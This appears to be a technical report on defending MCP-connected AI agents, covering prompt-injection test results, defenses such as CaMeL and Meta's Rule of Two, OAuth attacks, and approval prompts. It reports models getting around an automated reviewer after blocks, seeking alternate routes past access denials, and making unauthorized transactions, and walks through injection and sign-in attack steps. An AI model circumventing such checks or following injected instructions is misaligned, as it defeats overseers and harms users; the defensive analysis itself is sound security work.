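A model's resistance depends heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but fell to most attackers in the graphical one, where it worked by looking at a screen. A buyer who saw only the coding result would greatly overestimate the safety of an assistant that operates a browser. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar split for GPT-5.6. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content,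 as they would through a connector, worked more often.

Anthropic's later reports describe further gains in more general terms. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. But it also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can evidently get better at resisting instructions hidden in data while getting worse at refusing harmful requests from users.

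In another OpenAI test, the attack resembled persuasion by a stranger more than a disguised command. An agent had a browsing task and no internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve access that it shouldn't. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to make it tempting, and both models found the board almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posted instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

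### Why the number of attempts matters

A low attack success rate protects a user only if the attacker gets few attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634).

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how risk accumulates, and it overstates the risk when attempts are many. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, from which the formula predicts that about 98% of attackers would succeed within 20 attempts. In the test, only 78.6% had succeeded after 200. The likely reason is that attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and nearly always fail in others, so an attacker who has already failed fifty times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

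Astra's two failure rates, 0.21% and 8.5%, are more consistent than they look because the second allows 15 attempts. If all scenarios were equally hard, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, roughly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test. That is fairly close for two different sets of attacks.

Claude Fable 5's figure of 0.41% is harder to interpret. If it is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to attack. Comparing products requires knowing which of the two each developer measured.

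Anthropic's coding agent withstood all 720 attempts in the test reported in August, but this doesn't prove that it is immune. If the attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 0.42% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of 720 attempts is too small to establish that.

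The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the connector. Hartley Joinery sends the firm perhaps one invoice a month, and a string of odd notes would attract attention. Someone who files issues on a public code repository, or writes to a published email address, can try every day. Attackers can also rehearse on their own copy of the product, unseen by the victim, and then use only what worked. They can also spread their attempts over many victims. An attack that works once in a thousand times would still succeed against about a hundred people if the attacker sent it to a hundred thousand.

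### Filters and second opinions

A filter is a separate program that examines text before the model acts on it. Some filters look for injections in incoming documents, and others check the action the model proposes. Filters are attractive because developers can update them in hours without retraining the model.

Defenses have had mixed results so far. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. In the graphical test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

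False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose an office assistant reads 10,000 documents, ten of which contain injections, and a filter catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It would catch nine or ten attacks and raise about a hundred false alarms. With about nine in ten alarms false, staff would soon stop reading them. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer alarms but let more attacks through.

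A developer can also ask a second language model to judge whether a proposed action looks safe. Zhang and colleagues tested this as an alternative to their evidence gate. They built five versions of a judge on GPT-5.4, which let through 79% to 99% of the unsafe actions. A judge reads much the same text as the model it supervises, so a web page that misleads the first model into believing it belongs to the supplier will probably mislead the judge too. The comparison is a little unfair to judges in general, because the tests included false appearances as well as hidden instructions, and a newer model might do better. But the results give no reason to treat two models as independent checks.

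### Attackers who adapt

Many tests replay a fixed collection of attacks, so they measure how well a defense stops attackers who didn't know about it. An attacker who knows the defense can revise an attack after it fails. Researchers found in 2025 that attackers who adapt this way defeat most published defenses.

Gray Swan's result for Astra is based on attacks from contests held months before the model's release, so none were written with Astra in mind. Someone who spent a week attacking Astra alone might achieve a success rate higher than 8.5%. Claude Fable 5's 0.41% is more impressive in this respect because the attacks were adaptive, but it covers only coding, where Claude models were already strong.

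Zhang and colleagues attacked their own defense, a gate that relies on programs to gather evidence from a web page. At first, 15% of the attacks on those programs got an unsafe action past the gate. After four repairs, none of 1,700 attempts across 17 categories of attack succeeded. One repair detects letters that look identical but come from different alphabets, which can make a false web address look real. Another compares the page's code with the description the page supplies to screen readers. When the researchers removed repairs one at a time, some attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

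Zero successes in 1,700 attempts puts a statistical upper bound of 0.22% on the attacks' success rate, but only for the 17 categories the researchers thought of. Attacks of another kind could succeed every time, as those in some of the 17 categories did before the repairs.

Nobody has proved that training models to resist hidden instructions will fail against adaptive attackers, and the newest test results are much better than those of a year ago. But test results cannot guarantee that a model will resist the next attack. Such a guarantee requires the system to have a property that holds whatever the attacker writes.

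### A planner that never reads the data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, aims for this kind of property. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the design closest to their own gate and note that it "tracks typed values through a privileged runtime". A typed value is a piece of data with a declared form, such as a date or an email address, and the runtime is the ordinary software that carries out the model's plan.

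Suppose the office manager types "Tell Hartley Joinery we'll pay invoice 1041 on its due date." A system built this way would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the list of tools. It doesn't see the invoice. It writes a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. Where a step requires reading free text, such as finding the due date in the PDF, the software hands the text to a second model. That model has no tools, and it must answer in the form that the program specifies.
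4. The software attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each call, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might be that an email may go only to an address from the manager's request or the firm's own contacts.

The program for this request might look like this, in simplified form:

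```
bill    = open_invoice("1041")
due     = ask_reader(bill, "When is payment due?", answer = date)
address = look_up_contact("Hartley Joinery")
send_email(address, "We will pay invoice 1041 on " + due)
```

Suppose the PDF contains an instruction to send the joiner the other suppliers' prices. The second model may follow the instruction, but it can return only a date. The program has no line that opens the other invoices, and nothing in the PDF can add one, because the planner finished writing the program before the PDF was opened.

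The system guarantees that text in the data can't change which steps it takes, and that the rules on labels restrict where each value can go. This guarantee holds for any wording of the attack, including new ones, regardless of how capable either model is. It does require that the software has no serious bugs and that someone has written the right rules.

The PDF can still contain false information, so the second model might report a false due date or, in a different task, a false account number. Zhang and colleagues built their gate to catch false facts of this kind. Free text is harder to contain than a date. If the manager asks for a summary of the invoice, the summary can include whatever the supplier wrote, and only the labels then prevent it from being sent somewhere it shouldn't go.

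The last gap in CaMeL is specific to connectors. The planner has to read the tool descriptions to know which tools exist, and under MCP each server supplies its own, so a poisoned description would reach the model the design is supposed to protect. CaMeL suits a fixed set of tools whose descriptions the developer has written or checked. It gives much less protection to someone who adds a stranger's server, unless the host freezes and reviews the descriptions first.

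The design also rules out some tasks. If the manager asks the system to "do whatever Dana's checklist says," it can't plan the steps until the checklist has been read. The system could read it, draft a second plan and ask the manager to approve that, but the protection would then depend on the manager noticing a bad step. The design best suits tasks whose steps the user could have listed in advance.

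Other defenses let the model make the plan but restrict its individual actions. In an adversarial test by Zhang and colleagues, a system modeled on one such defense, Progent, allowed 23.3% of the unsafe actions, while their own gate allowed none. Rules for actions are evidently not enough if the facts that the rules depend on come from the model.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two, published in 2025, is much easier to adopt than rebuilding an assistant around a planner and a reader, which few firms can do. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these powers within one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside. If a job needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

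Meta's rule closely resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft. The main difference is that Meta's third condition covers changing something as well as sending data out. An agent that can delete files but cannot contact anyone therefore meets Meta's third condition but not Willison's.

An ordinary email assistant has all three powers. It reads mail from strangers, it can search the whole mailbox, and it can send messages. The rule leaves its developer with several options:

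- The assistant reads everything and drafts replies, but the manager presses "send". The developer also has to stop it from displaying outside images and links.
- It sends messages by itself but reads only mail from colleagues. This is weaker than it sounds, because a colleague may forward a stranger's email, and an attacker may have broken into a colleague's account.
- It reads and answers strangers' questions by itself from a separate mailbox that contains nothing private. A shop could use it for inquiries about opening hours.

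None of the three is completely safe. The drafting assistant can still give the manager a false summary, and the one that answers strangers can still send them something embarrassing. The rule limits the harm an injection can do but doesn't prevent the injection.

The rule is also easier to apply to one product than to a collection of connectors. An assistant that complies may break the rule once the manager adds a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone. No single server can detect this, because each has information only about itself. The host can, and it could stop the assistant from sending anything as soon as a stranger's text enters the session.

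Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, make a more general argument for putting limits in the host. They sorted attacks on MCP by the part of the system that could stop each one earliest, with a second part as a fallback. The host has access to both the proposed call and the state of the whole session, and it is the last place where a program can intervene before a tool runs. They also mapped existing defenses onto this scheme and found that most focused on tools, with persistent gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply of packages. The mapping doesn't measure how well the defenses work, so an area with many defenses may still be weak.

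### Limits in current products

Products have adopted narrower limits than CaMeL's. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode only reduces the ways data could get out, as does Anthropic's restriction on which addresses Claude may open.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox. Before it runs certain commands outside the sandbox, a second model decides whether they are safe, a procedure called Auto-review. This reviewer might make a mistake, so it isn't a firm limit like the sandbox. OpenAI also tested whether its models try to get around Auto-review after it blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited a badly configured reviewer. Astra didn't try in any run.

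Astra complied less often when the obstacle came from its surroundings, such as an "access denied" message. It looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, and Sol did so in 64%. The situations were mostly low-stakes and involved no attacker. Even so, if a connector blocks one route to a record and leaves another open, a persistent model may find the open one by itself.

ChatGPT's agents also come with a confirmation policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. It looks like a limit but works like training, because it is text that the model has to obey. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, OpenAI measured how often agents did something harmful with and without it:

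| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a lot and the newer one only slightly. It barely changed how often Astra leaked data, probably because a model that doesn't detect a leak won't ask about it. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

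### What strict limits cost

The main objection to strict limits is that people install connectors to use data sources and tools together. An assistant that can't both read email from outsiders and check the calendar can't arrange a meeting with a supplier.

The available measurements support the objection. When Maloyan and Namiot isolated the servers from one another, most attacks that spread between them failed, but the agent also completed about a third fewer tasks. The evidence gate disrupted fewer tasks, though about one legitimate task in seven still failed in the live-browser trial. Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate by replacing assumed evidence with evidence that real programs had extracted from 500 items. None of its decisions became more permissive, but 117 became stricter, and each of these errors could interrupt a task.

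Whether such a price is worth paying depends on how often attacks come and how much they cost. A limit pays for itself when:

chance of an attack × reduction in attack success × harm > reduction in completed tasks × value of a task

In Maloyan and Namiot's figures, isolation reduces attack success by 52.6 percentage points and completed tasks by 32.4. If, for illustration, one task in a thousand includes an attack, isolation is worthwhile only when the harm from a successful attack exceeds about 600 times the value of a completed task. If a completed task saves the manager a dollar's worth of time, that threshold is about $600, which is less than Hartley Joinery's invoice.

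Isolation is harder to justify when the model is better trained to resist attacks. If the model followed only 1% of attacks without isolation, isolation could prevent at most that 1%, and the harm would have to exceed about $32,000 to justify losing a third of the tasks. A firm might then reasonably drop a blanket restriction. It would have much less reason to drop a limit on payments alone, because such a limit interrupts few tasks and guards against the largest losses.

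## What authorization rules can and cannot prevent

A payment limit built into an access token can work without relying on the model. MCP's authorization rules govern how a client obtains such a token, what the token permits and which server may accept it. The maintainers have changed these rules in every revision since launch, mostly to stop specific attacks on the sign-in process.

### One sign-in from start to finish

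MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, which has four parties. In the invoice example, the office manager is the user and the chat application contains the client. The MCP server gives access to the invoices. The authorization server checks who the manager is and issues tokens. The accounting company may run its own authorization server or use another company's.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which goes roughly like this:

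1. The client asks the MCP server for invoices without a token. The server refuses, and its reply tells the client where to find the details of its authorization server and, ideally, which permission the request needs.
2. The client looks up the authorization server and identifies itself with a client ID.
3. The client generates a random secret and computes a hash of it. It then opens the authorization server's page in the manager's browser, passing along the hash, the permission it wants and the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
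4. The manager logs in and agrees that the chat application may read invoices.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
6. The client sends the authorization server the code and the original secret. If the secret matches the hash from step 3, the client gets a token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request it makes to the MCP server.

The secret and its hash are part of a safeguard called PKCE. Another program might intercept the code as it travels through the browser, but it can't exchange the code for a token without the secret.

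The token has a scope, which lists what it permits, and an intended recipient, the one server that should accept it.

### Five versions of the rules

| Version | Main change | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules | Nothing; developers devised their own |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE | Strangers calling a remote server; theft of the code |
| June 2025 | Each token names one recipient | A hostile server reusing a token at another service |
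| November 2025 | Client metadata documents | A program posing as a trusted application |
| July 2026 | Issuer checks; automatic registration deprecated | A client sending a code to the wrong authorization server; abuse of open registration |

Since June 2025, the client has had to state which server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server. Suppose the manager adds an exchange-rate connector that is run by a criminal and uses the same authorization server as the accounting company. If tokens named no recipient, the criminal could take the token the client sends for exchange rates and try it on the accounts.

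Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that tokens get a fixed recipient only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send the intended recipient's address even without that support, so that the protection starts working once the authorization server adds it.

Authorization remains optional, so these rules apply only to developers who use it. Published accounts often wrongly describe it as mandatory. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", and Sohail makes a similar claim about the June 2025 version.

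### How a client proves who it is

Before a user can sign in, the client needs an ID that the authorization server recognizes. Developers traditionally got one by registering their application with each service by hand. That doesn't suit MCP, where a user may connect any application to any server. Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore recommended dynamic client registration in March 2025. The client sends its name and the address where the browser should deliver the authorization code to a public registration page, and immediately gets an ID.

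An attacker can use the same sign-in page by registering a program under the chat application's name, giving a return address on their own website and sending the manager a link. The link opens the genuine page, and if the manager approves, the code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started this sign-in and knows the secret.

Registration also caused problems for honest companies. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* says that registration forces servers to "manage unbounded databases" of clients and to trust what each client claims about itself. According to Alpic, Google and GitHub don't offer it, so developers who wanted to use those logins had to put another provider in front of them. AuthZed's *MCP and OAuth 2.1* cites an estimate by Obsidian Security that only 4% of authorization servers support it. The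 March 2025 recommendation therefore pushed developers toward intermediaries, which introduced a security risk of their own.

The replacement, introduced in November 2025, is the client metadata document. The client's ID is now a web address where the application's developer publishes a short file with the application's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the file to check them. An attacker can publish a file too, but only at an address they control, and they can't add their own website to the chat application's file. The OpenID Foundation (2026) points out that a firm can also use the documents to decide which applications to let in.

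The documents protect desktop applications less well. These applications usually receive their code at "localhost", which means "this computer". Malicious software on the same computer can use the genuine application's ID and wait for the code there. Authorization servers must therefore display the host name of the return address, and the maintainers recommend an extra warning when it is localhost. Authorization servers are also exposed to SSRF when they fetch a file from an address that a stranger supplied.

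The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, but it still works, and the maintainers have promised to wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature.

### Codes sent to the wrong server

In a mix-up attack, the client sends a code from an honest authorization server to one the attacker controls. The attack requires a client that uses several authorization servers, including the attacker's (Duende Software, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the problem is "more prevalent in MCP's single-client, many-server deployment pattern".

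The exchange-rate connector could carry out this attack when the manager signs in to it. The criminal's authorization server redirects the browser to the accounting company's real sign-in page and supplies the chat application's real ID. The manager sees a familiar page and approves. The accounting company returns a code to the chat application, which still has the criminal's server on record as the one handling the sign-in, so it sends the code and the PKCE secret there. The criminal can then exchange both for a token that gives access to the firm's accounts.

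Under the July rules, the client must record the identity of the authorization server, called the issuer, before it opens the browser. The honest server includes its own identity in its response. The client compares the two, finds that they differ, and stops without sending the code.

The check currently has a gap because authorization servers "should" include their name but don't have to. If the name is missing and the recorded server never advertised that it would supply one, the client proceeds. In a mix-up attack, the recorded server belongs to the attacker, who won't advertise this. The check therefore protects the manager only if the accounting company's server already includes its name. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

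The same revision also stops clients from reusing their credentials across authorization servers, so a client has to register again if a connector moves to a new authorization server.

### The proxy that acts for a stranger

Suppose the accounting company has no MCP server, so another firm runs a proxy server that relays requests to the company's ordinary interface. The accounting company doesn't let applications register automatically, so the proxy uses a single client ID with the company for all its users. Chat applications register themselves with the proxy.

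Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how an attacker can turn this arrangement into a confused deputy:

1. The manager signs in through the proxy in the normal way and agrees that the proxy may use the firm's accounts. The accounting company's site stores a cookie in the browser to remember this consent.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address on the attacker's own website.
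3. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts a sign-in for the new client.
4. The manager clicks the link. The proxy forwards the browser to the accounting company under the same client ID as before.
5. The accounting company's site finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy finishes the sign-in and sends a code to the attacker's website.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the firm's accounts through the proxy.

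The manager may see only a page loading. The attacker didn't steal a password, and no model was involved. The accounting company had genuine consent for the proxy, but it couldn't tell that the proxy was now acting for someone else.

To prevent this attack, the proxy must ask for consent itself. It must keep a list of the clients that each user has approved and check the list before step 4. The attacker's client isn't on the manager's list, so the proxy must show the manager a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and its return address. If the proxy records consent in a cookie, the cookie must name the approved client, because one that records only that "this user has consented" would recreate the original problem. The proxy must also wait for the manager's approval before it sets the cookie that tracks the sign-in. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the consent page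 with a crafted link.

The March 2025 rules described this kind of go-between sign-in and directed servers to check return addresses, but did not require consent for each client. When that consent is required, an attacker has to fool the manager, where before a click was enough. The manager can still make a mistake, because an attacker who registers under the chat application's name will produce a convincing consent page on which only the return address looks wrong.

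### Why a server may not pass a token on

A proxy's developer could avoid a second sign-in by having the proxy forward the client's token to the accounting company. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. A server must accept only tokens issued for it and must obtain a separate token for any service it calls.

Forwarding a token works only if either the proxy or the accounting company ignores the token's intended recipient. If the proxy accepts tokens meant for other services, someone who steals a token from any of those services can use it at the proxy. If the accounting company accepts tokens meant for the proxy, anyone holding one can go straight to the accounting company and bypass the proxy's limits, such as a cap on requests. The accounting company's logs may also attribute the proxy's requests to someone else, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

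This has happened in real software. *ADR-005*, a design record for Nextcloud MCP server, a connector to the file-sharing system Nextcloud, acknowledged that the connector's default mode violated the specification by passing users' tokens straight to Nextcloud. An optional mode exchanged each token for one that named Nextcloud as the recipient, which added some delay. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) also lists forwarding tokens without proper verification among the faults in such software.

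Even with separate tokens, the proxy still holds a token for the accounting company and can use it at any time for anything within the token's scope. The rule limits what thieves and other services can do with a token, but the manager still has to trust the company that runs the proxy.

### What the July 2026 revision removed

The July revision removed sessions, which relied on an ID that the client sent in a header with every request. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri describe these IDs as high-value targets for attackers. The revision also removed the opening handshake. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so a company can spread its traffic over many machines without sharing session records between them.

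Zavodchik and colleagues, who wrote Akamai's warning about the burden on developers, agree that removing sessions and limiting when servers can question the user eliminated real risks. SecurityWeek reports that developers now have more places to make mistakes in servers built on the protocol, though the protocol itself isn't becoming more vulnerable.

### State handles and returned state

Servers now issue identifiers, called state handles, to keep track of work between requests. If the accounting connector let the manager assemble a batch of payments over several requests, the state handle would identify the batch.

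Unlike a session ID, which traveled in a header outside the model's context, a handle arrives in a tool result and stays in that context. Pik (2026) warns in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that a handle could end up in a support ticket, a Slack message or a shared transcript, where someone else could copy it. Kale (2026) adds in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a prompt injection could make the model reveal a handle or use one that the attacker supplied.

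The maintainers' guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle under the user's ID, which the server takes from the verified token. Someone who copies the manager's handle from a ticket would then get an error, because their own token contains a different user ID. The maintainers also consider it useful that the model can see handles, since it can pass them from one tool to another.

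Tying handles to users is a good answer for servers that do it, but it is only a recommendation, and a server without authorization has no verified user to tie a handle to. It also doesn't stop an injection from making the model choose the wrong handle from among the manager's own. The model might approve last week's abandoned batch of payments instead of today's, and the server's ownership check would pass because both batches belong to the manager.

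Pik's comparison makes the old sessions look safer than they were. Pik describes them as bound to the user and the connection, but Zavodchik and colleagues warn that a stolen session ID was enough for impersonation. Each server's developer also affected how well the old IDs were protected. Neither Pik nor Zavodchik and colleagues report a real theft of a handle.

A related problem arises when a server pauses to ask the user a question and puts its progress in a block of data that the client returns with the answer. In the maintainers' example, a server asks whether to delete three files and sends a block that looks scrambled but is only encoded. A client could decode it to find the step number and the list of files, then change the list before returning it. This does little harm if the user could have deleted the newly listed files anyway, but it matters if the server relies on the list instead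 of checking permissions. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the specification warns developers to verify such data but doesn't prescribe a method.

### Headers, metadata and interactive pages

Requests sent over the web must now name the method and the tool in their headers as well as in the body. This lets a checkpoint in front of the server sort or block requests without reading the body. An attacker with a stolen token could exploit this by putting `find_invoices` in the header and a payment tool in the body. A checkpoint that permits only lookups would let the request through, and the server would make the payment.

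The maintainers anticipated this attack, and servers must reject requests whose headers and bodies don't match. The checkpoint's protection therefore depends on every server behind it performing this check. An injected instruction alone would rarely cause a mismatch, because the client's ordinary code writes the headers.

Each request also carries metadata, including the client's name and version. The client writes this metadata itself, and the protocol has no way to verify it. Zavodchik and colleagues describe a client that claims, in an added field, to be an authenticated administrator. A server that took the user's identity from the verified token would ignore the claim. Trusting such claims is an old mistake in web programming, but putting metadata in every request gives developers more opportunities to make it.

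The official MCP Apps extension is a bigger change. It lets a server send a small interactive web page, such as a form or a dashboard, that the host displays inside the chat application or code editor. The host must run the page in a sandboxed frame. The maintainers say that servers declare their page templates in advance so hosts can review them, and that anything the page does through MCP goes through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call.

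Those measures protect the host better than they protect the user. Pik warns that a page can imitate the editor's login form, and the user may type a password into it without any tool call. Reviewing the template also won't catch harmful content that arrives later as data. If Hartley Joinery could put a script into an invoice note, and a carelessly written dashboard ran it, the script could read whatever else the dashboard displayed. Zavodchik and colleagues expect attackers to use such scripts for phishing and data theft.

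Pik's remaining objection, that Roots "no longer exists", is weaker. Roots is the feature through which a client tells a server which folders to work in. The revision deprecated it, but it remains in the specification for now. Roots also never offered much protection, because a hostile server could ignore the list of folders. Pik's main example, an agent that opened 340 unrelated files and leaked passwords, dates from before the deprecation.

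Akamai and Backslash, Pik's employer, both have a commercial interest. Backslash sells software that runs on employees' computers, which is where Pik concludes that firms need protection. Both analyses predate the final version. Their technical points about unverified handles and metadata are sound, but they show where developers could make mistakes, not how often they do.

### How well deployed servers follow the rules

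Zhou and colleagues, whose survey found flaws in the sign-in process of all 119 OAuth servers it could test fully, also counted each kind. The most common were:

| Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Registration accepted any return address | 114 |
| Sign-in worked without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Consent page didn't show the return address | 72 |
| Sign-in accepted a return address that differed from the registered one | 28 |
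| Sign-in accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 |

The first row is less serious than it looks, because open registration is meant to let unknown clients sign up, and an attacker who abuses it still has to get a user to click a link and approve. But 72 of the servers also hid the one detail that could have warned the user.

Flaws can also combine. One server that let AI tools edit documents accepted a changed return address and didn't require PKCE. An attacker could create a link that omitted PKCE and sent the victim's authorization code to the attacker's website. No other check stopped the attacker from using that code to access the victim's account. A client that followed the rules couldn't have prevented this, because the attacker wrote the request.

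Another server, for managing databases, had a flaw specific to proxies. It put the client's return address into data that passed through the user's browser, and it didn't check whether the data had been altered. An attacker could replace the address and receive the authorization code. Seven of the 119 servers had this flaw.

These rates don't describe MCP servers in general because the researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised, and excluded 316 because of strict corporate access controls. The sample probably leans toward open and less carefully protected servers. Sign-in flaws are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and attackers could weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% in the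 MCP sample.

None of the nine flaws they looked for concerns the June 2025 rule on recipients. WorkOS (2026), which sells login services, wrote in September that developers' requests for a named recipient and servers' checks of it are "still widely omitted". This is a vendor's impression, not a count. Servers that use fixed tokens instead of OAuth can be less secure. In the cases Padilla reported to developers, such tokens were often predictable or empty, so they protected almost nothing.

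The survey also predates the July 2026 rules. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and toolmakers had working implementations within days, and Anthropic began adding support across Claude's products. This shows quick adoption of the new message format but is only weak evidence of sign-in security, because a developer can update the library and keep an old authorization server that doesn't include its name in responses or read client metadata documents.

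### A valid token and an unwanted payment

Now suppose every party follows every rule. The manager wants help paying bills, so the assistant's token permits both reading and paying invoices. A criminal who has broken into Hartley Joinery's email sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay it immediately. The manager asks only which bills are due this week. The model reads the invoice, follows the instruction and calls the payment tool.

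| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the right authorization server issue the token? | Yes |
| Is the token meant for this MCP server? | Yes |
| Is it still valid? | Yes |
| Does its scope include payments? | Yes |
| Did the manager want this payment? | The token can't show this |

The accounting service makes the payment. PKCE, the issuer check and the client's metadata document all worked as intended, because nobody stole a code or posed as another application. The service can tell from a token that the client may pay invoices for the firm, but not whether a particular payment was the manager's idea or a criminal's.

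A read-only token would have blocked this payment, so AuthZed, which sells authorization software, overstates the limit when it says that a token "cannot constrain what an authenticated agent does with its access". *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, goes further by keeping its own record of what each agent may do, so a token the server accepts isn't enough by itself.

MCP's rules for handling a refused request weaken the protection of a narrow scope. The server's refusal should state which permission is missing, and a client acting for a user should then try to obtain it. The manager's browser would open the accounting company's page, which would ask whether the chat application may make payments. This is a useful warning, because the manager had only asked about due dates. But the page asks about payments in general, and a busy manager may assume that the assistant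 needs the permission for its work. If the manager agrees, the client gets a new token that adds payments to its existing permissions, and the next hostile invoice won't trigger a warning.

A server can pause a call and ask the user to confirm the amount and payee of a payment. In the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, Supabase's head of product, welcomed the July revision's format for such questions as a way to get confirmation before a query deletes data. But the question and answer both pass through the host, so the server relies on the host to show the question to a person and not let the model answer it.

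## Whether approval, review and gateways catch harmful connectors

Most of what connectors do is subject to user approval. Hosts typically ask for approval once when the user connects a server, and many ask again before an individual call. When a server requests confirmation of a payment, this step protects the user only if they read the amount and the payee before clicking "allow".

### The click on "allow"

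When users approve a connector, they approve only what they can read at the time. Christian Schneider, a security consultant, cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients don't ask for approval again when a tool description changes. Reading the description closely may not be enough either. Shen and colleagues point out that attackers can hide instructions in characters that have no width on screen but still reach the model. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) reports that people in earlier user studies commonly had difficulty identifying malicious servers.

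The best data on approving individual calls comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

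The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an office manager approving a payment, and a careful person would probably do better. Low stakes less easily explain the effect of fatigue: testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People do read some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge than a single command does. This suggests that hosts should ask less often, and only before actions that matter. Model Context Protocol describes how tool annotations could help. If the user trusts the accounting server, the host could run `find_invoices` without asking because its annotation marks it as read-only, but still ask before a payment.

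Annotations don't yet show whether a tool reads private data, brings in untrusted text or can send data out. Several proposals that were open in March 2026 would add these labels, which would let a host detect when a session meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. A hostile server could still label its tools falsely.

Many users have turned off at least some approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

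### A model as the reviewer

Claude Code's checker is a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. It doesn't see tool results, so malicious instructions in an invoice can't reach it directly. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a call. But without this information, the checker can't tell whether the agent took an account number from a reliable record or made it up.

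In the first tests Anthropic published, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

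Anthropic said the checker was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of important infrastructure. The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because most of the testers weren't reviewing carefully.

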